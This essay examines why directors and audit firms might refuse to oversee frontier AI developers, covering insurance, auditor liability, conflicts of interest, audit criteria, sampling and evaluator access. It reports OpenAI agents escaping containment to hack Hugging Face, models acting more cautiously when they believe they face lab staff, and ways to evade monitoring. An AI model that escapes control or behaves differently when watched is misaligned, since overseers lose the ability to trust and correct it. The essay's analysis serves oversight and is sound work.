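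For now, Anthropic has a lot of money to do that with. The blogger thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had $131 billion on hand even before its public offering. An ordinary shareholder suit would not bankrupt such a company. But thezvi also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so an accident that stopped customers from using its models could cause trouble much faster than the cash balance suggests.

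A very large loss does not change what shareholders have to prove. Claimants would also have more to gain from suing a founder with billions of dollars than from suing a retired scientist on the safety committee. But the scientist would still need a lawyer, and an insolvent company could not pay for one.

### Exclusions for AI

Insurers can also remove the protection by refusing to cover AI at all. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an AI exclusion for its directors' and officers' policies, among others. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that the exclusion removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence".

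According to the insurance law blog Policyholder Pulse, the exclusion also covers statements about AI, alleged violations of AI laws, and demands or legal requirements to investigate or monitor AI risks. Almost any suit against a frontier developer's safety committee would fall under at least one of these headings. In the worked claim, a shareholder suing on the company's behalf would have no insurance money to settle for, so the directors' own $90 million would become the obvious target.

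Rough Notes' *AI Exclusions* lists AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE as other insurers that have developed restrictions on AI claims, though they may not all have put an exclusion like Berkley's in their directors' policies. No frontier developer is known to have accepted Berkley's wording, and one probably wouldn't if it could buy any other cover.

Many of the other new exclusions do not apply to directors' policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) reports that Verisk, which writes standard forms for insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies that covers losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage for which the company is liable. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general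 liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. That number is poor evidence that directors are losing their cover, and Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions as limited so far.

AI exclusions in directors' policies may still become common. According to *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they are fairly easy to avoid because they are not yet standard, but more insurers will probably adopt them. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow cover by changing definitions and basic policy terms, which a director is less likely to notice than an explicit AI exclusion.

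Bloomberg Law points out that insurers may also use older, broadly worded exclusions for cyber incidents or bodily injury to resist AI claims under directors' policies. Whether they succeed would depend on the wording. Boeing's insurers paid, so a fatal accident does not automatically leave directors without insurance.

If insurers did withdraw on a large scale, boards would probably not accept the loss of cover for long. In a companion article, Black and colleagues argue that markets and politicians have restored directors' near-complete protection whenever something threatened it, as the Delaware legislature did after Van Gorkom. But a new law or a new kind of insurance policy may come too late for directors who are already serving when an accident happens.

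Companies seldom publish the full terms of their directors' insurance, so outsiders cannot tell how well a particular safety committee is protected. A candidate can ask to see the policy before accepting a seat, to check how much of the cover is reserved for individuals rather than the company and whether any clause excludes claims arising from AI development.

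## Why an audit firm may refuse the work

A company's charter can free its directors, but not its auditors, from paying damages for carelessness. An audit firm signs a conclusion so that other people can rely on it. If the firm's carelessness makes the conclusion wrong, the firm can owe damages even if it acted in good faith. Most large firms are limited liability partnerships, so partners generally do not pay for a colleague's mistake, but the firm's money is still at risk.

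### Who could sue

The developer could sue the audit firm for breach of contract or negligence if the firm missed a failure it had agreed to test for. If the developer went bankrupt, whoever took charge of it could usually still sue. After Colonial Bank collapsed in 2009, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took it over and sued its auditor, PwC, for failing to detect a large fraud. A federal judge awarded the agency $625 million in 2018, and PwC settled for $335 million the next year.

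People who didn't hire the auditor find it harder to sue for negligence. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that had relied on a balance sheet certified by an accounting firm. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a single mistake could otherwise make accountants liable to any number of strangers for any amount. New York still requires the person suing to have had a relationship with the auditor that was close to a contract. Many other states also allow claims from a limited group of people who the auditor knew would rely on the work. If a developer told its auditor that a hospital group had asked to see the safety audit before buying the developer's AI agents, the hospital group might have a claim in those states.

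Illinois, which will require audits from 2028, has a statute protecting licensed accountants from most negligence claims by anyone other than their client. The main exception applies when the accountant knew that the client primarily intended the work to benefit or influence the person suing. An evaluator without an accounting licence could do the same audit and not have this protection.

Courts developed these limits mainly for people who had lost money. A bad safety audit could also lead to claims from people who were physically injured, which courts tend to be more willing to hear. In many American states, a firm that takes on a service needed to protect other people can owe them reasonable care even without a contract. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland faced injury claims after inspecting the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial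 silicone. TÜV Rheinland argued that its job did not include testing the implants. German courts rejected claims against it, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent. The auditor of a frontier developer might face similar claims, since it would also be examining a company's controls while any injury would come from the product.

Investors could also sue the audit firm if its conclusion entered an offering document. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers directors and any experts who agree to be named as having certified part of the registration statement. The firm can refuse its consent, but the developer's directors would have a reason to press for it, because the auditor's signature would leave them less to investigate and move some of their risk to the firm.

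### How firms limit what they can lose

Firms protect themselves mainly through the engagement letter, the contract that sets out the work. It can list what the firm will test, name the people who may rely on the report, and cap what the client can recover from the firm, often at a multiple of the fee. The client may also promise to pay if a third party sues the firm.

Firms cannot use all of these terms in every engagement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not treat a listed company's financial auditor as independent if the client has agreed to cover the auditor's negligence. In 2023, the SEC charged the accounting firm Prager Metis with putting indemnity clauses in the letters for more than 200 engagements. This rule would not normally apply to a safety audit, because it is not an audit of financial statements, so the firm would have more room to bargain.

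A cap on the audit firm's liability binds only the client that agreed to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm makes $1 million a year in profit on a $5 million safety audit. Each year it has a 1 in 500 chance of missing something and having to pay $1 billion, half to the developer and half to other people. Its average cost is $2 million a year, twice its profit. If the developer agrees to a cap of $15 million, the possible payment falls to $515 million and the average cost to $1.03 million a year, still slightly more than the profit. A promise by the developer to cover the other claims would help, unless the accident bankrupted the developer.

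Firms therefore also try to control who sees a report. The best-known model is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm reports on a technology company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The report is for the company and for customers who know enough to understand it, and the company does not normally publish it. An auditor working under the White House Accord could insist on similar terms, since the Accord does not require publication. The Illinois law requires the developer to publish a redacted copy, so an auditor there cannot keep the report within a small group. The auditor can still write in the report that only the developer and the state should rely on it, although a court might not accept that disclaimer in a published safety report.

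### Large accounting firms and small evaluators

A large accounting firm has the money to pay for insurance, lawyers and specialists, but that money also makes it a target for lawsuits. Deloitte's firms worldwide had combined revenue of about $70 billion in their 2025 financial year. No safety audit would add much to that, but a disaster at one client could damage the whole business. Arthur Andersen lost most of its clients within months of its 2002 indictment over its work for Enron. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had practically ceased to exist.

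A small non-profit evaluator has less to lose than an audit firm, and claimants would have less reason to sue it. But even a weak lawsuit might bankrupt it, because the legal fees alone could exceed its reserves. A developer might also require it to carry insurance that it cannot afford. If the evaluator could not pay damages, claimants might sue staff members who had personally been careless.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by reporting only what they measured. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave several models the same tasks but told them they were dealing with different people. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the person worked at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Transluce can publish this result without deciding whether any company's controls are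 good enough, but an auditor has to decide, and its tests could mislead it if a model behaves better for auditors than for the public.

Non-profits also face political objections. Eastland writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials distrusted many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A developer that wanted to please the White House might therefore prefer an accounting firm, even if a non-profit knew more about the models.

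### Conflicts of interest

An audit firm may have to decline a safety audit because of other work it does for the developer. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of a firm that tests safety controls it helped to design. A firm that had recommended a monitoring system would be reluctant to report later that the system was useless. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, an accounting firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited assessors, but the problem she describes is real.

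The SEC bars a listed company's financial auditor from designing the client's financial information systems and from having most kinds of direct business relationship with the client, apart from buying its products as an ordinary customer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that do these audits, but its inspections do not cover a safety audit for a frontier developer.

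An accounting firm doing a safety audit would instead normally follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. These standards cover formal conclusions on matters other than historical accounts. The AICPA has proposed changes to them, but firms would not have to apply the changes until June 2029, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*. The Illinois audits start well before then.

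The AICPA's ethics code also requires independence, but it is more flexible for these engagements. A firm cannot take responsibility for designing a client's controls and then examine them. It can usually keep consulting work unrelated to the subject of the examination, so a firm that gives a developer tax advice could still examine how the developer tests its models. An evaluator that is not an accounting firm does not have to follow the code unless a contract or law requires it.

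The large accounting firms also sell and use the developers' products. In May 2024 PwC announced that it would be the largest customer and first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. In October 2025 Deloitte and Anthropic announced that Deloitte would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 of its staff. The terms may have changed. Buying software at the normal price should not alone disqualify a firm. Reselling it is a bigger problem, because the auditor would earn more if customers trusted the product. Under the AICPA code, a joint business arrangement of this kind rules out an examination if it is material to either side.

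A firm in this position may refuse even if it doesn't fear a lawsuit. If the reselling and the consulting based on it bring in $50 million a year, a $5 million audit that puts that income at risk is bad business. EY has a different problem at Meta and at Google's parent, Alphabet, whose accounts it has long audited. It already has to satisfy the SEC's independence rules at both companies, which might make it a good candidate for the safety audit, but a dispute over a model could damage a much older and larger engagement.

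A firm could also lose its independence after accepting the work. Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside developers' offices. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, objected that auditors who join the staff for drinks on Fridays become their friends and find it harder to criticise them.

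### Cryptocurrency clients

Accounting firms have stopped working for a new industry before. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, other exchanges wanted to show that they still held their customers' coins. Binance, the largest exchange, hired the accounting firm Mazars to produce a "proof of reserves" report. Mazars compared Binance's bitcoin holdings with its customers' balances at one moment in November. The holdings covered 97% of what customers were owed, or 101% after allowing for bitcoin that Binance had lent to customers against other assets.

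Mazars carried out procedures that it had agreed with Binance and reported the results, but this was not an audit and Mazars gave no opinion. It did not test whether Binance's internal controls worked or add up all the company's debts. Binance still presented the report to its customers as reassurance, and critics pointed out how little it covered. On 16 December 2022, just over a week after the report came out, Mazars confirmed that it had paused proof-of-reserves work for the whole cryptocurrency sector. It said it did this because it was concerned about how the public understood the reports.

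Binance said it had also approached several large firms, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), and that they were unwilling to do this work for a private cryptocurrency company. This is Binance's account, and it does not include the firms' reasons. Armanino, which had audited FTX's US business, ended its cryptocurrency audit practice in the same month. FTX customers had sued both Armanino and Prager Metis, which had audited FTX's international business. In 2024 Prager Metis agreed to pay about $1.95 million to settle SEC charges over its FTX audits and its indemnity clauses.

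Not all the firms left the industry. Deloitte continued to audit Coinbase, a listed exchange whose accounts must follow ordinary accounting rules. The firms seem to have been most wary of private clients that wanted a narrow report that the public would mistake for a full audit. An AI developer could easily create the same confusion by hiring a firm to check only whether staff review the alerts from its monitoring software, and then advertising its models as independently audited.

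Clearer rules later helped to bring firms back. In January 2026 the head of PwC's US firm told the Financial Times that it would take on more cryptocurrency work, and mentioned the GENIUS Act, the 2025 federal law on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value). The AICPA had already written criteria for reporting on stablecoins, and it urged regulators to use them in rules under the act, according to its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy. So firms may have refused the work in 2022 as much because rules were lacking as because of the industry itself.

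### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

Firms have accepted work that was nearly as unfamiliar, such as auditing large online platforms in the European Union. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, which include assessing and reducing risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children.

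Most of the companies published their first audit reports in late 2024. EY audited Google's services, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Some of the auditors were not accounting firms. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, which specialises in assessing AI systems. So some firms accepted the work even though the reports would be public and the social harms they covered were poorly defined.

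The act made the work easier to accept. It names the possible opinions (positive, positive with comments, and negative) and requires the platform to cooperate. An auditor may leave out of its conclusion anything it cannot examine or reach an opinion on, if it explains why. The independence rule is also fairly precise. The auditor must not have provided other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the next 12.

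Where the European Commission was already investigating whether a platform had broken a rule, several auditors, including EY in its work for Meta, used their freedom to give no conclusion on that rule. They explained that the Commission had not finished its case. The Commission might contradict a finding of compliance a few months later, and a finding of breach might give it evidence against the auditor's own client.

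This protected the auditors, but it left readers without an answer on some of the most disputed questions. An AI developer's auditor may well want to do the same after an accident, when regulators and claimants are investigating and the public most wants to know whether the controls worked. A cautious firm would find the Illinois law and the Accord easier to accept if they clearly allowed this, but the audits would then be less useful.

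### What the profession says in 2026

Accountants have mostly said publicly that they want AI work. In a joint report, the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart called the profession "ideally positioned" for the work but expected challenges to affect how quickly firms expand, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at the AICPA, made a similar case in the Journal of Accountancy, citing accountants' credibility and skills. KPMG already sells AI assurance, as Bramwell (2025) reports in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*. All of them stand to gain from more demand for audits.

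Some people who sell this work also want stricter rules. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The argument is self-interested too, but it suggests another reason to refuse the work. A firm that plans six months of testing cannot match the price of one that plans six days, and without a minimum standard the developer can choose the cheaper offer.

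The AICPA is now building a product for this market. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA had joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. Their product combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, the start-up's own standard, and adds new quarterly tests of the agents. It gives accountants a familiar form of report and leaves the technical testing to specialists. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the product is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, which is after the Accord's deadline for hiring auditors.

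An AIUC-1 assessment is also much narrower than an audit of a frontier developer. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm accredited to do these assessments, explains that AIUC-1 covers individual agents and agent systems. The auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, while AIUC tests it with thousands of hostile prompts. Sensiba's first AIUC-1 client was Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. The possible loss from an agent that gives a customer the wrong refund is far smaller than from a model that helps someone attack a power grid. A firm could therefore certify customer service agents and still refuse to give an opinion on how OpenAI trains its models.

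AIUC has conflicts of interest of its own. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The article compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they would lose money if insured agents failed. Fortune (2025) reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, was an early investor in AIUC. The Illinois independence rule may not cover a stake that a developer's founder holds in a certifier.

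KPMG had one of its own AI agents certified under AIUC-1 in August 2026 and announced that it would also join the group of companies that helps shape the standard. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certificate was evidence of rigour but did not eliminate risk. A firm that signed a safety opinion on a frontier developer would want to include the same caveat in its report and would want the public to read it.

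No large accounting firm is known to have publicly refused a safety audit of a frontier developer, or to have accepted one under the Accord. The legal risks and conflicts give firms good reasons to be careful, but the evidence so far that they would refuse comes from the cryptocurrency industry.

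## The view that the task is too loosely defined to accept

An audit firm or director willing to accept the legal risk might still decline the job because they cannot tell what they would be vouching for. An engagement letter can cap an audit firm's liability, but someone must first specify what conclusion the firm is being asked to give. No candidate is known to have given this reason publicly, so the case for it rests on the wording of the promises and on the rules auditors already follow.

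### Four different questions

Suppose a developer's monitoring software raises an alert when an AI agent does something suspicious, and company policy is that a trained employee reviews every serious alert within four hours. An outsider could ask four things about this control:

- Does it exist? The auditor looks for the policy, the software and the staff, which might take a few days.
- Is it well designed? Four hours is too long if an agent can break into another company in ten minutes, and the software may not recognise the most dangerous actions.
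- Did it operate as intended? The auditor checks whether staff reviewed the alerts on time over a stated period.
- Is the model safe? Staff could follow a good policy every time and the model could still do harm in a way that nobody had thought to monitor.

Under the White House Accord, the outside firm mainly assesses whether the developer's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", which includes whether they exist. But the Accord leaves the design of the controls largely to the developer, and it does not call for a conclusion about the model. Accountants already distinguish design from operation in SOC 2 work. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

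The Accord's signatories have described it more broadly. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a post reproduced by The Western Journal that people could now be more confident that every lab's technology "will work as intended". But the Accord's auditor would have checked only the controls.

Directors face a similar problem, because their committee has to get problems fixed and some have no known remedy. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI lab Transluce, told Krywko that the written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised whom they were talking to. The reasoning of newer models no longer shows this, so it is harder to spot when they adapt their behaviour to the person. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he said. If an auditor reported this to a safety committee, the members could not get it fixed, and the Accord mentions no alternative, such as accepting the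 risk in writing.

### Criteria

Auditors measure a company against criteria, which need to be precise enough for two competent auditors to reach much the same answer. "Staff deal with alerts promptly" fails this test, but "a trained employee reviews every serious alert within four hours" probably passes. The AICPA's attestation standards allow US accountants to accept an engagement only if the criteria are relevant, objective, measurable and complete, and only if the report's readers will be able to see them. An accounting firm that had only the Accord's one page to work from might have to decline the engagement.

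Letting the developer write the criteria would favour vague promises. A company that promised a review within four hours would fail if its staff took five, while one that promised "appropriate" review could pass after taking a week. The Illinois audits will have a similar weakness, because the auditor will judge each developer against a framework the developer wrote.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* fairly argues that rules prescribing each technical safeguard could soon be out of date, which is a reason not to fix every detail of the auditor's tests. But criteria can be specific without naming a technology. For example, a developer could promise to test its monitoring every month against simulated attacks and fix whatever the monitoring missed, and an auditor could check that promise whatever software the company used.

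In November 2026, Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, criticised the Accord for not defining who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argued that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She also warned that a narrow scope could leave out major risks, and that customers might mistake a favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants the signatories to define the work so that firms like hers can do it properly. Her article is good evidence that people in the trade find the task underspecified, but she was not explaining why firms refuse it.

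### Scope

Even with good criteria, an auditor has to decide which parts of the company to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an audit can be accurate about one part and misleading about the whole. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led the project. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the non-profit to promote outside audits and help set standards for them (Fortune, 2026).

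Developers run many versions of their models, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the best-known product is well controlled and never look at a riskier system used only by staff. The OpenAI agents that hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped OpenAI's own containment, so an audit of the public version of ChatGPT would have missed them.

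A developer might also relax a filter or give a model a new tool without altering the model itself, and an auditor's earlier tests would then be weak evidence about the new setup. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat carries out a harmful task that software has split into harmless-looking steps. And a developer may protect its public service well but leave the model's files easier to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

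Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. This would make the report more useful but the job much larger. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it does not understand. Few firms today could promise a team with that range of expertise.

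An auditor's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions on which a conclusion depends and to withdraw it when those conditions change, but they acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new assessment. A firm that took the work now would have to agree with the developer on that threshold in the contract.

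### What 60 clean alerts would show

Sampling also limits what an auditor can conclude, even about a control as simple as alert review. Suppose the monitoring software raised 10,000 serious alerts last year. The auditor picks 60 at random, checks what staff did about each, and finds none mishandled.

If staff mishandled a proportion *p* of all the alerts, the chance that 60 random ones would all be clean is roughly (1 − *p*)^60. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. So the auditor cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that staff mishandled about 490 of the 10,000 alerts. If they had mishandled 100, the auditor would still have found no failures in the sample about 55% of the time.

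A larger sample helps, but it soon becomes expensive. The auditor would need about 300 clean alerts to show with the same confidence that staff mishandled no more than 100 overall. Lowering that limit to 10 would require about 2,600 clean alerts, more than a quarter of the total. Financial auditors can often tolerate a few errors in a sample of invoices because small errors usually add up to a small sum, but a single mishandled alert could be about an agent breaking into a hospital.

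This calculation assumes that the auditor chose the alerts at random from the full list. If the developer chose them, or if they all came from one product, the 4.9% figure would not apply to the rest of the list.

The sample also cannot reveal harmful actions that raised no alert. If agents did 50 dangerous things that the software missed, the auditor could check all 10,000 alerts without finding any of them. The auditor would have to search ordinary activity, where such actions might be extremely rare, or simulate attacks and count how many the software caught. If the software caught all 60 of 60 simulated attacks, by the same arithmetic it could still miss up to 4.9% of attacks like those, and it might miss far more of the kinds the auditor had not thought of.

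A careful firm could comfortably sign a statement that staff had handled 60 randomly chosen alerts according to company policy, but the developer's customers would learn very little from it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors offer two standard levels of assurance, which a hurried reader may confuse. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor states that, in their opinion, the controls operated effectively. Limited assurance requires less work, and the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest that the controls failed.

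The AICPA's current standards do not let accountants give limited assurance on internal controls. A US accounting firm following them would have to either carry out a full examination or perform a list of agreed tests without giving a conclusion, as Mazars did for Binance. The firm might not be ready to carry out a full examination, and it would know that the public misread Mazars's report.

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale designed for AI, with four "AI Assurance Levels". Their cost estimates are, by their own account, very uncertain.

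| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; tests of one system through its interface, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more; samples of logs, internal safety documents, interviews with staff | Problems in systems it did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
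| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-year, and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 with heavy investment in the methods. They admit that level 1 work would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

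Their sample conclusions are narrow. At level 1, the auditor might write that in three weeks of testing "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At level 2, it might confirm that the company had followed its own release procedure for one model. In neither case would the auditor have to claim that the model is safe.

A scale like this would let a firm say in advance how much it was promising. But the Accord does not mention levels, and the paper has no official standing. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Transluce and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would probably do or sell such assessments, though not every contributor endorses every claim in it.

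### What outsiders may see and publish

An auditor can vouch only for what the developer lets it examine, and its conclusion is of little use to the public if the developer can edit it. When Amodei proposed putting evaluators inside developers' offices, he said Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not to redact findings merely because they were unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company starting from that position had "already lost the game in terms of safety". The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expected commercial and political motives to decide what the company redacted. Chiodo also thought that documents alone, even a million of them, were of little use to auditors, who mostly need to talk to people.

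In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Days later, Anthropic announced more generous terms for METR, a non-profit that evaluates whether people could lose control of AI systems. According to a later Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

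The accounts differ on METR's access to the models' architecture, meaning their internal structure. NDTV describes it as off limits to METR, along with customer data and legally privileged information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic can redact certain details of the architecture from METR's reports. An evaluator can take a fact into account without publishing it, but may unknowingly reach the wrong conclusion if it never sees the fact. Architecture could matter a great deal here because it can affect whether a model reasons in words that people can monitor.

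Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. For now, a firm that accepted SecureBio's terms would be lending its name to a review that the client could keep private if it was unfavourable.

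Even METR's access may be more than six people can use. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, predicted that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave some unreviewed. METR has promised to describe the limits of its work openly, which would at least show readers what it had not covered.

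OpenAI has also promised to embed outside assessors. It had already let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the Hugging Face hack. On 9 October it said it was finalising contracts with assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI made that statement while defending its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, about a week earlier. Two of them linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

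Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

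Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he took this to imply he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that the company's remaining staff would now be afraid to work closely with outside safety groups.

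OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described in their public letter. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right.

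The dispute matters to an evaluator whichever side is right. If the former employees are right, OpenAI punished people for conversations that an outside investigation needed. If OpenAI is right, staff who worked closely with evaluators still broke its rules on sensitive information, and their colleagues may now say less to be safe. Before accepting an engagement, a firm could ask for a written list of what employees may tell it and a promise that nobody will be penalized for answering its questions. Private interviews with staff, which METR asked developers in October to allow, would also help.

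### Whether auditors need settled standards first

Financial auditors started work long before their standards were settled. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies to appoint auditors but did not require the auditors to be accountants. American accountants did not formally adopt general auditing standards until 1948, 15 years after federal law began to require audited accounts for public share offerings. The profession might never have gained the experience it needed to write complete rules if firms had waited for those rules before accepting work.

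The firms that went first took a risk, though. In 1938 it emerged that the American drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of inventory and customers' debts. Its respected auditor, Price Waterhouse, had missed the fraud because it examined the paperwork without visiting the warehouses, which was ordinary practice at the time. The firm returned more than $500,000 in fees. The scandal led the profession to tell auditors the following year to observe inventory counts and confirm debts with customers. A cautious partner today might prefer to let another firm make the mistakes that improve AI auditing.

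Early auditors of AI can nevertheless influence the terms. A person familiar with METR's talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations, and METR obtained publication rights that other evaluators do not have. Developers also want help setting the terms. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a US standards body modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. A firm that already had a frontier developer as a client would probably have more say in such a body than one that had avoided the work.

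METR's example is more encouraging for other evaluators than for accounting firms. METR can publish what it found, explain what it could not see, and leave readers to judge. An accounting firm giving an opinion has to conclude whether a company met the criteria, and if the criteria are unsuitable, its professional standards require it to refuse the work.

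## The view that directors would carry responsibility without power

Accountants have professional standards for when to refuse an engagement, but directors have none, so a candidate for a safety committee has to judge whether the seat carries enough power to be worth taking. Suppose an auditor reports that a new model can help people break into power stations. The committee wants to delay the release, but the chief executive wants to go ahead. If the committee can only advise, its members' names will make the release look more careful than it was, and they may have to answer for it later.

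The evidence for this view also comes from the companies' own rules rather than from candidates. A candidate would want to know who could remove them, whether they could stop a release, who would keep them informed and whether they would have staff.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has the strongest written powers of any such body. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, after accepting conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its board fills its own seats.

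The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On these questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, saw a "pretty active role" for the committee in the deal, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

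But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, the chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model and accepts whatever risk remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation first, but the chief executive appoints its members and can decide without it. The committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

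Under that wording, a model is released unless the committee or the board intervenes. In practice, the committee seems to do more. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said its requests for more data before final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback. His testimony, reported by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, is the best public evidence that the committee has real power.

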